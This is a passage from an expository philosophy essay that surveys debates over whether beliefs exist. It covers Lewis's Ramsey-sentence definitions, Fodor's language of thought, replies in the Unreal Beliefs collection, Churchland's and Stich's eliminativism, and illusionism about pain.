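Even if the story is possible, the thoughts Jones posits might be only a convenient device. Many philosophers of science in Sellars's day took this view of molecules. They held that a gas behaves *as if* it consisted of molecules, and that saying it behaves that way *because* it does consist of them adds nothing. Sellars thought this was a mistake. In his view, the things we observe and the things we posit differ in how we know about them, not in the kind of existence they have.

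Neptune is a good example. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and astronomers in Berlin then saw it through a telescope. Neptune did not change when they saw it, but they gained a second way of knowing about it, as Dick does when he learns to report his thoughts.

Le Verrier used the same method to explain irregularities in the orbit of Mercury. He posited a planet close to the Sun, called Vulcan, and a French country doctor reported seeing it. But Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit without it. So neither a useful theory nor a sincere report guarantees that a posited thing exists. Garfield describes the inner episode as Jones's "great discovery", but Jones could have told his neighbours the same things even if he had been wrong.

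Dick's case is better than the doctor's in one respect, because the doctor made only one report, while Dick makes many and usually gets them right without checking his own behaviour. Sellars remarks that this training might not have worked. Since it did, something in Dick must connect his reports with what he goes on to do. This is evidence that Dick has some inner state, but not that the state resembles speech.

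Sellars left the final verdict to science, which he called "the measure of all things" in describing and explaining the world. This principle can also count against thoughts. Paul Churchland, who studied under Sellars, used it to argue that there are no beliefs.

### Defining "belief" and "desire" together

The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) thought the story of Jones was false but useful. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972), he called it a good myth because our words for mental states mean what they would have meant if someone like Jones had introduced them. On this view, whether the words name something real depends on whether anything fits the theory that gives them their meaning, regardless of how the words actually originated. Lewis also had a method for stating what something must be like to fit the theory.

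He introduced the method with a detective story. A detective gathers everyone in a country house and explains that three people, X, Y and Z, conspired to kill the owner. He describes what each of them did but does not say who they are. His listeners understand him because "X" means whoever did the things he says X did. If they later learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, they do not need a further theory to conclude that X is Plum.

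Mary's umbrella can serve as an example of the method applied to the mind. Suppose that this is all there is to the everyday theory of belief and desire:

1. Dark clouds and forecasts of rain usually cause the belief that it will rain.
2. Wearing good clothes usually causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief and the desire together usually cause a person to take an umbrella.
4. The belief, with or without the desire, usually causes her to say "yes" if someone asks whether rain is coming.
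5. The desire, with or without the belief, usually causes her to walk round puddles.

We can write the whole theory as T(*b*, *d*), where *b* is the belief and *d* is the desire. Replacing the two mental terms with variables gives T(*x*, *y*), and putting "there are" in front turns this into the complete statement ∃*x* ∃*y* T(*x*, *y*). In English, the statement is that there are two states such that clouds and forecasts usually cause the first, good clothes usually cause the second, the two together usually make a person take an umbrella, the first usually makes her say "yes" when someone asks about rain, and the second usually makes her walk round puddles.

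Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who devised the technique. It makes the same predictions about clouds and umbrellas as the original theory, but without using the words "belief" and "desire". Lewis then used the Ramsey sentence to define those words. The belief that it will rain is the first of the pair of states that fits the theory, and the desire to stay dry is the second.

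Defining the terms as a pair solves an old problem. The belief leads someone to take an umbrella only in combination with the desire, so defining either one by its effects seems to require the other. Stalnaker explains in *Lewis on Intentionality* that a description can introduce several names at once, as when a story about two people and how they are related introduces "Jack" and "Jill". The full everyday theory mentions many more than two states, and Lewis would define them all together.

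In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis called a definition of this kind "a vindication of theoretical terms", because it shows that there is no good reason to want to do without them. He conceded that it might also look like a way of getting rid of beliefs, since it shows how to do without the word. Behaviourists had tried to define mental terms by behaviour alone, whereas Lewis's definition refers to whatever causes the behaviour.

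It also explains how a belief could turn out to be a state of the brain. Philosophers often compare this with the discovery that water is H₂O, and Lewis notes that they usually describe scientists as choosing to treat the two things as one because it makes for a simpler theory. Lewis thought that such identifications follow by logic. If the belief is whatever state does a certain job, and neuroscientists find that a certain neural state does that job, then the belief is that neural state. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis calls himself "a realist and a reductive materialist about mind", and adds that the identity is contingent. It could have been otherwise, just as a team whose captain is Ann could have chosen Bob.

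Lewis's method also shows how "belief" and "desire" could fail to refer. They refer if some pair of states fits everyday psychology closely enough. Everyday psychology probably contains mistakes, so Lewis required only that most of it be true of the states. If no pair of states fits closely enough, the terms refer to nothing, like "phlogiston".

If neuroscientists found two states that do everything in the list, except that good clothes have no effect on the second, that would surely be near enough. But suppose they found one process that responds to clouds and moves Mary's hand towards the umbrella, and a completely separate one that makes her say "yes" when someone asks about rain. No single state would then do most of what the theory attributes to the belief, which would be a problem for a realist. Lewis gave no rule for the many cases in between.

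### Fodor's argument from success

Lewis's method shows what it would take for beliefs to exist, but not that they do exist. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) argued that they do, mainly on the grounds that everyday psychology works so well. Suppose that a stranger telephones him in New York and asks him to give a lecture in Arizona next Tuesday. Fodor says that he will be on the three o'clock flight, and on Tuesday the stranger goes to the airport and finds him there. Physics is our best science of how objects move, but it would be of no use for predicting where Fodor's body will be next Tuesday, and the best method is to ask him.

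In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), the Polish philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko sets out the realist argument in order to criticise it. The argument's premises are that folk psychology is extremely good at predicting behaviour, that beliefs are among the things it posits, and that the posits of extremely successful theories are real. The conclusion is that beliefs are real. A journal issue devoted to the book, also titled *Unreal Beliefs* (Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski 2025), collects ten replies to Posłajko and his answers.

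Successful prediction does not always require knowledge of causes. Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses by counting the months between earlier ones, without knowing what an eclipse was. People's behaviour may also be regular enough to predict in this way. Posłajko accepts that we predict each other remarkably well, but he says this supports realism only if we succeed *because* we rely on a theory of inner states. We might instead have a practical skill that we describe in terms of beliefs only afterwards. Tadeusz Zawidzki, a contributor to the Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski collection, objects that if the concept of belief were no help in predicting anything, it would be a mystery why people use it all the time, especially in detective work and long-term planning.

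Posłajko replies that a belief on its own predicts very little. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Crispin Wright, a man who believes the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in because he likes cold water or wants to show off his British fortitude. But Lewis's method would lead us to expect this, since on his account beliefs produce behaviour only together with desires. If we know the man wants to show off, we can predict that believing the water is cold will make him more likely to plunge in.

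The Babylonians predicted eclipses by continuing a series, but the stranger in Arizona may never have dealt with Fodor before. One short conversation changed where Fodor would be on Tuesday, and no record of his earlier movements would have revealed this. So the success of everyday psychology shows that what people do depends in an orderly way on what they have seen and heard, including things that are new to them. It doesn't show that each belief is a separate inner state, and Dennett thinks a pattern in behaviour is enough for beliefs to be real. Churchland rejects the argument at the first step, because he denies that folk psychology is successful.

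### The language of thought

Fodor counted a state as a belief only if it met three conditions. It must be about something, so that it can be true or false. It must have causes and effects. And the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of it, such as that beliefs usually combine with desires to produce suitable actions.

It is not obvious how a physical state could meet all three conditions. A belief seems to affect what we do because of what it means, but one part of the brain can affect another only through its physical properties. Fodor's answer came from computers. Suppose Mary sees that the lawn is wet and reasons, "Either it rained or the sprinkler was on. The sprinkler was not on. So it rained." A machine can do this without understanding anything about sprinklers, as long as it is built to store A whenever it has stored two strings of the forms "A or B" and "not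 B". The machine responds only to the shapes of the strings, but if the first two are true, the third must be true too. A physical process can therefore follow the steps of good reasoning.

For this to happen in a brain, thoughts must have parts that can recur in other thoughts, as words recur in sentences. This is the *language of thought* hypothesis. The language need not be English or anything like it, and infants and other animals might have one too.

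Fodor also argued for the hypothesis on the grounds that the ability to think is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that Ann phoned Bob can also think that Bob phoned Ann. If each thought were a separate state without parts, this would be a strange coincidence. A tourist who has memorised phrases from a phrasebook may be able to ask where the station is without being able to say anything else about stations. People who speak the language can say more because they know the words and how to combine them. If thoughts also consist of parts, a person who can combine the parts in one order can combine them in the other. Fodor concluded that thoughts do have parts, and that they belong to a system that is a language in the sense his hypothesis required.

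The argument gives a good reason to think that thoughts have structure, but they might not be structured like sentences. They could be structured like maps, since someone who can draw a map with the church north of the pub can also draw one with the pub north of the church. Systematic thought might also be explained without inner structure. We might refuse to say that a child thinks that Ann phoned Bob until she can also make sense of the idea that Bob phoned Ann. Systematic thought would then be partly a result of our standards for crediting people with thoughts. Fodor could reply that we would still need to explain the ability that lets a child meet these standards.

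Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum took a different approach in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). Instead of arguing from one general fact about thinking, they listed six features that a language of thought should have:

- It has separate parts, so that one part can change while the others stay the same.
- A part remains the same whatever role it has, as Ann is the same in "Ann phoned Bob" and "Bob phoned Ann".
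- It can apply a predicate to a subject, as the sentence "the box is red" does.
- It has logical operators such as "not", "and" and "or".
- Its representations can feed into many different inferences, whatever their source.
- Its contents can be abstract, like the idea of a container as opposed to the look of a particular box.

A system could have some of these features without the others. If they keep turning up together in experiments on perception, infants and other animals, as the three philosophers argue they do, a language of thought would explain why. The philosophers allow that some thinking takes other forms, such as images and maps. Their case is therefore less ambitious than Fodor's but easier to test. It is also mainly about the format of inner representations. Something in the visual system could have all six features without being what people normally call a belief, so this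 evidence supports the mental machinery Fodor proposed more directly than it supports the everyday concept of belief.

### Inner states that are not about anything

The philosopher Amir Horowitz accepts much of this machinery but thinks Fodor was wrong about what it does. In his contribution to *Unreal Beliefs*, he argues that the states we call beliefs are real and cause what we do, but are not about anything. He denies that any concrete thing could be about anything.

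Horowitz begins with a principle that many realists about science accept. A successful theory may contain parts that contribute nothing to its success, and that success is evidence only for the parts that do contribute. When we say that Mary believes she will stay dry if she takes an umbrella, we attribute to her state both a content, concerning umbrellas and rain, and a logical form, "if A, then B". Horowitz thinks the form is enough to explain why our predictions succeed, because states with the right forms can combine as the steps of an argument do, whether or not they mean anything. Physical descriptions of the brain could not replace the forms in this explanation, because people can hail a taxi with many different movements, and everyday psychology groups them all as the same act.

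Fodor's own account of computing makes this argument hard to dismiss, because the machine that reasons about the sprinkler responds only to shapes. But nobody could predict an umbrella from logical form alone. An inner state of the form "if A, then B" could just as well lead Mary to buy a train ticket. To predict what she will do, her neighbour also has to know that this A goes with clouds and forecasts and this B with staying dry. Horowitz can reply that these connections are only causal, and that being causally connected to something is not the same as being about it. Someone like Dretske, who held that the magnets in marine bacteria represent the direction of safe water, would answer that being about something consists in having the right kind of causal connection to it, together with a function. They would then still disagree about what it takes for a state to be about something, even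 though they agreed about what is in Mary's head.

### Beliefs and the rules of reasoning

Piotr Kozak, a Polish philosopher, argues that beliefs exist and have both content and causal powers. His argument, in the same collection, starts from the fact that people can follow rules of reasoning, such as the rule that if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. It does not depend on how well we predict each other.

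Psychologists have tested this rule with four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. In the version Kozak describes, the cards show 3, 8, blue and red, and people must say which to turn over to check that every card with an even number is blue on the back. The answer is the 8 and the red card, since an even number behind the red would be a counterexample. In the original study, by the British psychologist Peter Wason, fewer than ten per cent of people answered correctly. Kozak points out that some people did get it right and that people can learn to do it, although the low success rate might suggest that logic has little influence on how people think.

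Kozak borrows the next step from the nineteenth-century German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. A rule can apply to people only if they are able to follow it, so a law that tells drivers to exceed the speed of light cannot bind them. If rules of reasoning apply to us, they must be able to affect what we think and do. He argues that beliefs make this possible. A person who accepts the rule, and accepts that A implies B and that B is false, comes to believe that A is false and may act on it. Unless something supernatural is involved, the earlier beliefs must have helped to cause the later one. Their content must also stay the same over time and from one person to another, since otherwise nobody could tell whether two people were following the same rule.

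Kozak models his argument on the well-known argument that we should accept the existence of numbers because our best scientific theories require them. In his view, our best theories of reasoning require beliefs in the same way.

Posłajko answers that a rule can apply to people in a weaker sense. We can judge someone's reasoning by the rules of logic even if she never adopted them, much as we can judge her grammar even if she never decided to follow the rules of English. On his account, people pick up habits of reasoning without intending to, others criticise the bad ones, and the habits gradually improve. He also mentions a problem with adopting rules of logic, since a person seems to need some logic already to apply a new rule.

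This problem shows that reasoning cannot always begin with a belief about the rules. But Posłajko's account does not fit every case equally well. If someone fails the card task, listens to a two-minute explanation and then solves a similar problem about train tickets, she has not gone through a long process of correction. The meaning of the explanation changed what she did, so it is natural to say that she now believes something she did not believe before.

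Even so, Kozak's conclusion is weaker than Fodor's. He does not think beliefs have to be sentences in a language of thought, and he counts dispositions as real causes. He even suggests that beliefs might be like a score of 10 on the Apgar scale, which doctors use to rate the condition of newborn babies. No baby had such a score before someone devised the scale, but a baby with a score of 10 is in a definite condition that has effects. Many philosophers who think beliefs are only patterns in what people do could agree with that.

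### How much a realist can give up

Fodor holds that beliefs are sentence-like, meaningful and causal. Horowitz gives up only the meaning, while Kozak keeps the meaning and the causal role but does not insist on the sentence-like structure. Witold Hensel, another contributor to the collection, thinks realists have made such concessions too freely. He blames the widespread assumption that we find out whether beliefs are real by asking whether belief is a natural kind.

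On one influential theory, a word for a natural kind refers to whatever kind of thing people were dealing with when they introduced the word, even if they were badly wrong about its nature. "Water" referred to H₂O even when people thought that water was an element. Hensel argues that applying this theory to belief lets realists keep their view whatever the evidence. In the 1980s, philosophers on both sides took everyday psychology to imply that beliefs are separate, sentence-like states. When critics argued that certain neural networks might contain no such states, the philosopher John Heil replied that beliefs need not be separate. Other critics have argued that a person's beliefs would have to be largely consistent, and that no inner states are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum replied in 2018 that beliefs need not be consistent either. A man might store the belief that Marty loves cheesecake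 in one part of his brain and the belief that Marty hates it in another, and act on each at different times. Each reply may be reasonable, but if realists can give up any claim about beliefs and still hold that beliefs exist, it is no longer clear what they are claiming.

On less demanding theories, a natural kind needs to do little more than support reliable generalisations. Evidence could show that belief fails this test, but Hensel argues that passing it would prove very little. For well over a thousand years, doctors classified some people as choleric, which they attributed to an excess of yellow bile. The category was part of a theory that unified medicine and psychology, and it gave doctors many predictions that were useful by the standards of the time. If this kind of success is enough to make a category real, choleric personality may be as real as belief.

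Posłajko replies that realists can be held to account more easily than this. He thinks philosophers care about beliefs because they want to know whether any state both has a content and causes behaviour. Someone who gives up either condition may keep using the word "belief" but is talking about something else. By this standard Horowitz is not a realist about beliefs, although he considers himself more of a realist than Posłajko.

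Hensel proposes that philosophers stop asking about the concept of belief in isolation, and that realists say which generalisations about beliefs they accept and how these compare with everyday psychology. Lewis's method already requires this, since it defines belief by a list of such generalisations and allows the word to refer to nothing if too few of them are true. Hensel's first objection therefore has much less force against Lewis than against philosophers who treat "belief" like "water". But Lewis's "near enough" leaves room for a milder version of the same problem. If the man with two beliefs about cheesecake is typical, everyday psychology does not clearly predict what he will bring to Marty's birthday party. Realists can call this a surprising discovery about beliefs, but Hensel points out that eliminativists can welcome it too, because Churchland always accepted that the brain represents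 the world and expected psychologists to replace the everyday account of how it does so.

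## The eliminativist case: beliefs and desires belong to a false theory

Eliminativists accept much of what Sellars and Lewis said about the word "belief", including that it names something only if enough of everyday psychology is true, but they think too little of everyday psychology is true.

Skinner wanted psychologists to do without inner causes, whereas eliminativists expect neuroscientists to find the real ones and doubt that these will be beliefs or desires. If Mary's neighbour says she took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, an eliminativist would say that he has named the wrong inner cause. Both views threaten folk psychology. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, defend belief against the eliminativists but accept that folk psychology would be in trouble if Skinner's psychology turned out to be correct.

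### Demons and sensations

The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend (1924–94) introduced the position in two papers of 1963, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*. He thought that we ordinarily conceive of mental states as non-physical. Many philosophers saw this as a problem for materialism, since a brain process could not then be a pain. Feyerabend concluded instead that if materialism is true, nothing fits our ordinary conception, and we should be prepared to give it up. His view still allows that something happens when someone stubs a toe. As Closer To Truth's *Feyerabend's Revisable, Disposable Mind* describes it, the experience may be real while "pain", "thought" and even "the mental" belong to an obsolete way of describing it.

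The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) supplied the best-known comparison. In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, Rorty (1965) imagines a tribe who think that demons cause disease. After eating sacred mushrooms, their witch-doctors see a blue demon with a long nose beside anyone with epilepsy and a fat red one beside anyone with pneumonia. A visitor tells them that germs cause pneumonia and mushrooms cause hallucinations. A clever witch-doctor replies that the visitor has shown only that demons and germs always occur together.

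The visitor cannot refute the witch-doctor with a failed prediction, because none has failed. Rorty thinks the visitor can only say that medicine is simpler without demons. Anyone who still believes in them has to explain why only witch-doctors can see them and why germs cannot cause disease on their own. Future scientists might make the same argument about sensations. They would tell a man who says he is in pain that he has been reporting the activity of certain nerve fibres all along, and that he could talk about the fibres instead.

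Rorty did not expect anyone to take this advice. He wrote that only "a fanatical materialist" would think it worth the trouble, and claimed only that we *could* stop talking about sensations without losing any power to describe or predict. But the same is true of tables, which we could in principle describe as clouds of molecules. Rorty held that we say there are tables but no demons only because it would be extremely inconvenient to stop talking about tables.

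That is hard to believe, because a table's existence does not seem to depend on how useful the word "table" is. A better explanation is that a cloud of molecules can do what we expect of a table, such as hold up plates, while nothing in modern medicine is much like a demon. Rorty also left it unclear whether he was denying that sensations exist or saying that they are brain processes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, William Lycan and George Pappas argued in 1972 that he could not claim both. The two claims conflict because someone who says that pains are brain processes accepts that pains exist.

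### Is folk psychology a theory?

Rorty left thoughts out of his argument because their being about things raised separate problems. They became the main target for Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, who unambiguously meant that there might be no such states. He began by comparing the laws of everyday psychology with those of physics:

- If something has a mass of *m* and a net force of *f* acts on it, it accelerates at *f*/*m*.
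- If someone believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion or distraction, she believes that *q*.

The first law uses relations between numbers to describe how objects move, while the second uses relations between propositions to describe how people think. On this view, it is not mysterious that a belief can be about rain, because "that it will rain" specifies what Mary believes in the same way that "60" specifies her weight in kilograms. And if the second law belongs to a theory, that theory could be false.

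Churchland argues that introspection is not enough to show that we have beliefs, though most people would say it is. The argument builds on Sellars's story of Jones, whose neighbours learned to report their thoughts by learning a theory. If introspection consists of applying a theory to oneself, it is only as reliable as the theory. People once felt certain that they could see the sphere of the heavens turning every night, because they were applying a false theory to what they saw.

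Some psychologists and philosophers deny that everyday psychology is a theory. According to *simulation theory*, Mary's neighbour predicts what she will do by imagining himself in her place and seeing what he would decide, so he needs no laws about belief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that eliminativism doesn't require everyday psychology to be a theory. It needs only the premises that our concept of belief sets some requirements and that nothing comes close to meeting them. We can deny that cherubs exist, for example, even though they don't belong to any scientific theory.

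### Churchland's three charges

Churchland first argued that everyday psychology leaves much unexplained. It offers almost no explanation of why people sleep, what mental illness is, how memory finds the right item so quickly or how anyone hits a moving car with a snowball. He thought it was especially bad at explaining learning. It treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but a baby first has to learn how to form and store beliefs, and that learning must work in some other way.

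Horgan and Woodward reply that nobody should expect a theory of why people act as they do to also explain sleep or depth perception. The history of chemistry supports them. Eighteenth-century chemists used the same principles to explain why metals shine and how they form compounds. Lavoisier's theory dealt only with the compounds, and his critics complained that it left the shine unexplained. Phlogiston is one of the eliminativists' favourite examples, but the theory that replaced it at first explained less in this respect than its rivals.

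The point about babies is harder to dismiss. Fodor would reply that babies have a language of thought from birth, and so do not need to learn how to have beliefs. A realist who finds this implausible can concede that much learning does not consist of acquiring beliefs. That would limit what everyday psychology explains, but it would not show that Mary learned nothing about the weather from the forecast. Churchland himself says that such failures prove the theory superficial but do not yet prove it false.

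Next he argues that everyday psychology has made no progress since the Greeks. People once applied it far more widely, and thought that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous. They have since stopped applying it to nature, but they explain each other hardly any better than Sophocles did. Skinner had made a similar complaint in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), remarking that Aristotle could not follow a page of modern physics but Socrates would have little trouble following a modern discussion of human affairs.

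Horgan and Woodward doubt that everyday psychology has changed so little. They suggest that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained behaviour mainly by fixed traits of character, as Jane Austen does, while people in the twentieth century appealed more often to the situation and to unconscious motives. This is a conjecture, and it has more to do with which beliefs and desires people cite than with the idea Churchland attacks, that beliefs and desires cause actions. Their better reply is that most people use everyday psychology to explain particular events, not to discover new laws. Our ancestors knew that a rock can break a pot and that a camel will die without water. These judgements are still true, though we have hardly improved on them.

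The fact that people stopped attributing beliefs and desires to the wind and the moon can also count in the theory's favour. Treating the sea as angry did not help sailors predict storms, but a person who treats a colleague as angry can often predict what the colleague will do next. If people kept the theory only where it worked, they were treating it much as scientists treat theirs.

Churchland thought everyday psychology did worst on his remaining test, how well it fits with the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience form a connected account of human beings. Physicists could *reduce* the theory of heat to the theory of moving molecules because they could match the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules and recover the old laws from the new ones. Churchland saw no prospect of matching beliefs with anything in neuroscience in this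 way. He thought everyday psychology looked the way alchemy must have looked when modern chemistry was taking shape.

Horgan and Woodward agree that a neat reduction is unlikely but deny that beliefs need one. They cite the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that every particular mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. Fodor's example of money shows how this could be true. Every payment is a physical event, and people don't doubt that payments happen just because no single description in physics covers coins, cheques and electronic transfers.

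Churchland replied that defences of this kind could save almost any theory, even alchemy. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits, and thought that one of these, which they called mercury, made metals shine and melt. A stubborn alchemist could say that "ensouled by mercury" describes any material that shines, melts when heated and mixes with other such materials, whatever it consists of. Chemistry could never refute him, because he would be talking about a more abstract level of organisation.

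So the fact that beliefs *might* exist without reducing to neuroscience is no evidence that they do. But Churchland's comparison also depends on his claim that alchemists' limited control over metals came mostly from practical skills learned as apprentices, and hardly at all from the theory of spirits. The comparison does not settle whether the success of everyday psychology also comes mostly from practical skill rather than theory, which was the issue in Fodor's argument from success.

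Churchland called everyday psychology "quite probably" false, but he concluded from the three charges only that we should take its elimination seriously. The replies do not defeat that modest conclusion. They show that each charge is compatible with the existence of beliefs, but a theory can survive many such charges and still be false. The replies do, however, leave him without a positive reason to expect that neuroscientists will find nothing like beliefs.

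### Stich and states sorted by content

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the American philosopher Stephen Stich objected to how everyday psychology classifies mental states. It sorts beliefs by their content, so two people who both believe that it will rain have the same belief. Stich thought this was a poor way for a science to sort anything.

Stich's example was an elderly woman, Mrs T, who in her youth had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley. Late in life she began to lose her memory. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she would say that he had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead. It is hard to say whether she still believed that McKinley had been assassinated, because she could repeat the sentence but had lost most of the beliefs that normally go with it. Stich thought that we describe people's beliefs by comparing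 those people with ourselves, so our descriptions become vague or fail when the person is very young, mentally ill or from a very different culture.

Stich proposed instead to keep Fodor's comparison of the mind to a computer but ignore what the stored strings mean. Psychologists could then describe which inner strings Mrs T still has and which inferences she can no longer make from them.

This might be good advice for psychologists, but beliefs, like weeds, could exist without being a useful category for science. Stich saw the problem himself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The strings he wanted psychologists to study would do much of what people expect beliefs to do, so discovering them could look more like vindicating belief than refuting it.

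In 1990 he tried to close this gap with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon. They considered artificial neural networks that store many facts across the same set of connections. If such a network has learned that dogs have fur and that cats have paws, no separate part of it stores just one of these facts, so we could not say that one fact caused a particular answer while the other played no part. We do seem to make such distinctions in everyday psychology, for example when we say that Mary took an umbrella because of the forecast and not because she wanted to return it to a friend. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like these networks, nothing in the brain is a belief. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied that careful analysis can sometimes identify which stored information contributed to an answer, even in such a network. Others denied that beliefs have to be separate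 inner items.

### Can anyone believe that there are no beliefs?

Many critics have thought that eliminativism refutes itself. They say that anyone who sincerely asserts something expresses a belief, so an eliminativist who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs must believe it, which makes her claim false.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" does not contradict itself, and it would be true of a world that contained only rocks. The alleged problem is with asserting it, since assertions are supposed to express beliefs. But that premise belongs to everyday psychology, which the eliminativist thinks is false. She will say that something other than belief goes on in people who make assertions.

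Churchland illustrates this with an argument he credits to the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought a substance called vital spirit made the difference between living and dead things. Someone who denied that it existed might have heard this reply: if you are right, you have no vital spirit, so you are dead, and your words are only noise. The argument fails because it assumes that living things need vital spirit, which is the point in dispute.

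The American philosopher Paul Boghossian put forward a subtler version in 1990, arguing that the reasons for denying that beliefs have content apply equally well to sentences. An eliminativist who accepts this has to say that no sentence has conditions under which it is true. But she also says that everyday psychology is false, and it is hard to see what this can mean if no sentence is ever true or false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that Boghossian still assumed an account of meaning and truth that an eliminativist may reject. They accepted that she would need to replace that account, and thought this made her view implausible but not incoherent.

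That seems right, and it also shows where the comparison with vital spirit is weak. Biologists no longer need vital spirit to explain in detail how an organism stays alive. Eliminativists have no comparable account of what people do when they assert, deny or argue for something. Churchland offered deliberately speculative stories about what might one day replace talk of beliefs. In one, people communicate through devices that link their brains directly. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and Churchland estimated that they could carry at least 200 million bits of information a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. People linked in this way might understand each other without attributing any beliefs. The story makes a future without the word "belief" easier to imagine, but it does not explain what Churchland was doing when he argued for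 his view in the paper.

### Stich's change of mind

Stich later decided that he had been wrong to infer from the falsity of everyday psychology that beliefs do not exist. The inference requires an account of *reference*, the relation between a word and what it names, and philosophers disagree about what that relation is.

The step works on Lewis's account, but it fails if "belief" names whatever its first users were in contact with, as some philosophers think "water" does. The Greek philosopher Anaximander thought that the stars were openings in wheels of fire. He was badly wrong, but he was still talking about the stars, and nobody concludes from his error that stars don't exist. If "belief" works like "star", everyday psychology could be almost completely false and people would still have beliefs.

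Both accounts have trouble with some cases. Lewis's does not settle how wrong a theory can be before its terms refer to nothing. The account based on contact makes it hard to deny that demons exist, since the witch-doctors' word might turn out to name germs. Stich came to doubt that there was any principled way to tell whether a change of theory shows that something never existed or only that people had been wrong about it. This doubt undermines eliminativism, but it does not help realists, who need the same distinction to say that beliefs have survived.

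The difficulty matters less when the facts are extreme. If neuroscientists found inner states that did nearly everything beliefs do according to the everyday theory, beliefs would exist on both accounts. The choice between the accounts matters when the match is partial, as the evidence about memory, networks and Mrs T suggests it is.

### Felt states

A person can doubt that beliefs exist and still be certain that toothache hurts. In 1981 Churchland thought that sensations were ceasing to be an obstacle to materialism, and he directed his argument at propositional attitudes such as belief and desire. Other philosophers have challenged felt states directly. In 1978 Dennett argued that the ordinary concept of pain contains two claims that cannot both be true: that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain, and that pain is awful by nature. Patients who have taken morphine sometimes report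 that they are in severe pain but do not mind it. Either they are mistaken about being in pain or pain need not be awful. Dennett suggested that the concept is too defective to name anything real, though one could instead keep the concept and drop one of the claims.

In 2016 the British philosopher Keith Frankish defended a more general view, which he called *illusionism*. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a toothache hurts or a lawn looks green, *phenomenal properties*. Illusionists say that introspection misrepresents experiences as having these properties. On this view, a man with toothache is in a real state, which he detects when he attends to it, but the state's special felt quality is an illusion.

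The standard reply is that there is no room for an illusion here. A straight stick can look bent in water because its appearance is distinct from its shape. But if it feels to someone as though he is in pain, then he is in pain. The American philosopher John Searle held that, for consciousness, the appearance *is* the reality. The Australian philosopher Kurt Baier had already pressed a similar objection against materialists in the 1960s. According to Rorty, Baier allowed that a perfect brain scanner might show that a man who said he was in pain was lying, but thought it made no sense to suppose it could show that he was mistaken. Rorty thought that the man's authority reflected our present rules for talking about sensations, and that these rules could change.

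Frankish answers Searle by separating two meanings of "seem". When a man seems to himself to be having a greenish experience, he represents himself as having one. That representation can be false, and it need not have the quality it represents, just as a picture of a fire need not be hot. This makes illusionism consistent, but illusionism still has to explain how a false representation makes toothache strike people as so obviously awful. A critic can say that the awfulness has only moved from the tooth into the way introspection represents it. Until someone explains in detail how the illusion arises, the realist about pain has a stronger case than the realist about belief. People are often wrong about what they believe, as when a man sincerely says he trusts his brother and then counts the money twice. It is much harder to find a convincing example of someone being wrong about whether his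 tooth hurts.

Illusionism is also hard to reconcile with a complete rejection of intentional states. An illusion is a state that represents something falsely, so an illusionist needs at least some inner states that are about something. Someone who denied both phenomenal properties and all representation would have to explain why people say they are in pain without appealing to how anything seems to them.

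### Who still denies that there are beliefs?

Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski write that hardly anyone now defends the radical form of eliminativism about belief, mainly, they think, because people seem unable to do without the central concepts of folk psychology in either everyday life or the sciences of the mind. An eliminativist could reply that people always find a theory indispensable until they have a better one. But more than forty years after Churchland's paper, neuroscientists have not produced a replacement that people could use for everyday tasks such as arranging a meeting.

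Eliminativism may never have had many wholehearted supporters. William Lycan observes that no one accepts it without qualification, and that the Churchlands and "Stich in some moods" endorsed it only as a plausible conjecture or a good bet. Alex Rosenberg is one of the few recent philosophers to go further. In *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018), he argued that neuroscience has found nothing in the brain with the content of a belief or desire, so historians who explain events by what people believed and wanted are mistaken. Horowitz's view that inner states are real but not about anything is similar, although he counts himself a realist.

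Other philosophers use the label for something weaker. Paul Griffiths wants psychologists to drop the category of emotion because it groups quick, automatic reactions such as fear with more complex states such as jealousy. He does not deny that people are afraid or jealous. William Ramsey argues in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021) that proposals like this break up a category and should not count as eliminativism. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, objects to Ramsey's emphasis on what exists, and argues that Feyerabend, Rorty and Stich were mainly concerned with how scientists should revise or abandon psychological concepts when evidence counts against them. On this reading, claims about what does not exist come afterwards.

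If Tümkaya is right, the position is easier to defend but implies much less about Mary. A psychologist can be willing to give up the concept of belief if the evidence requires it and still think that Mary believes it will rain. Most of those who now doubt that beliefs are inner causes are fictionalists or defenders of a pattern view, not eliminativists.

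## Beliefs as patterns of behaviour and disposition

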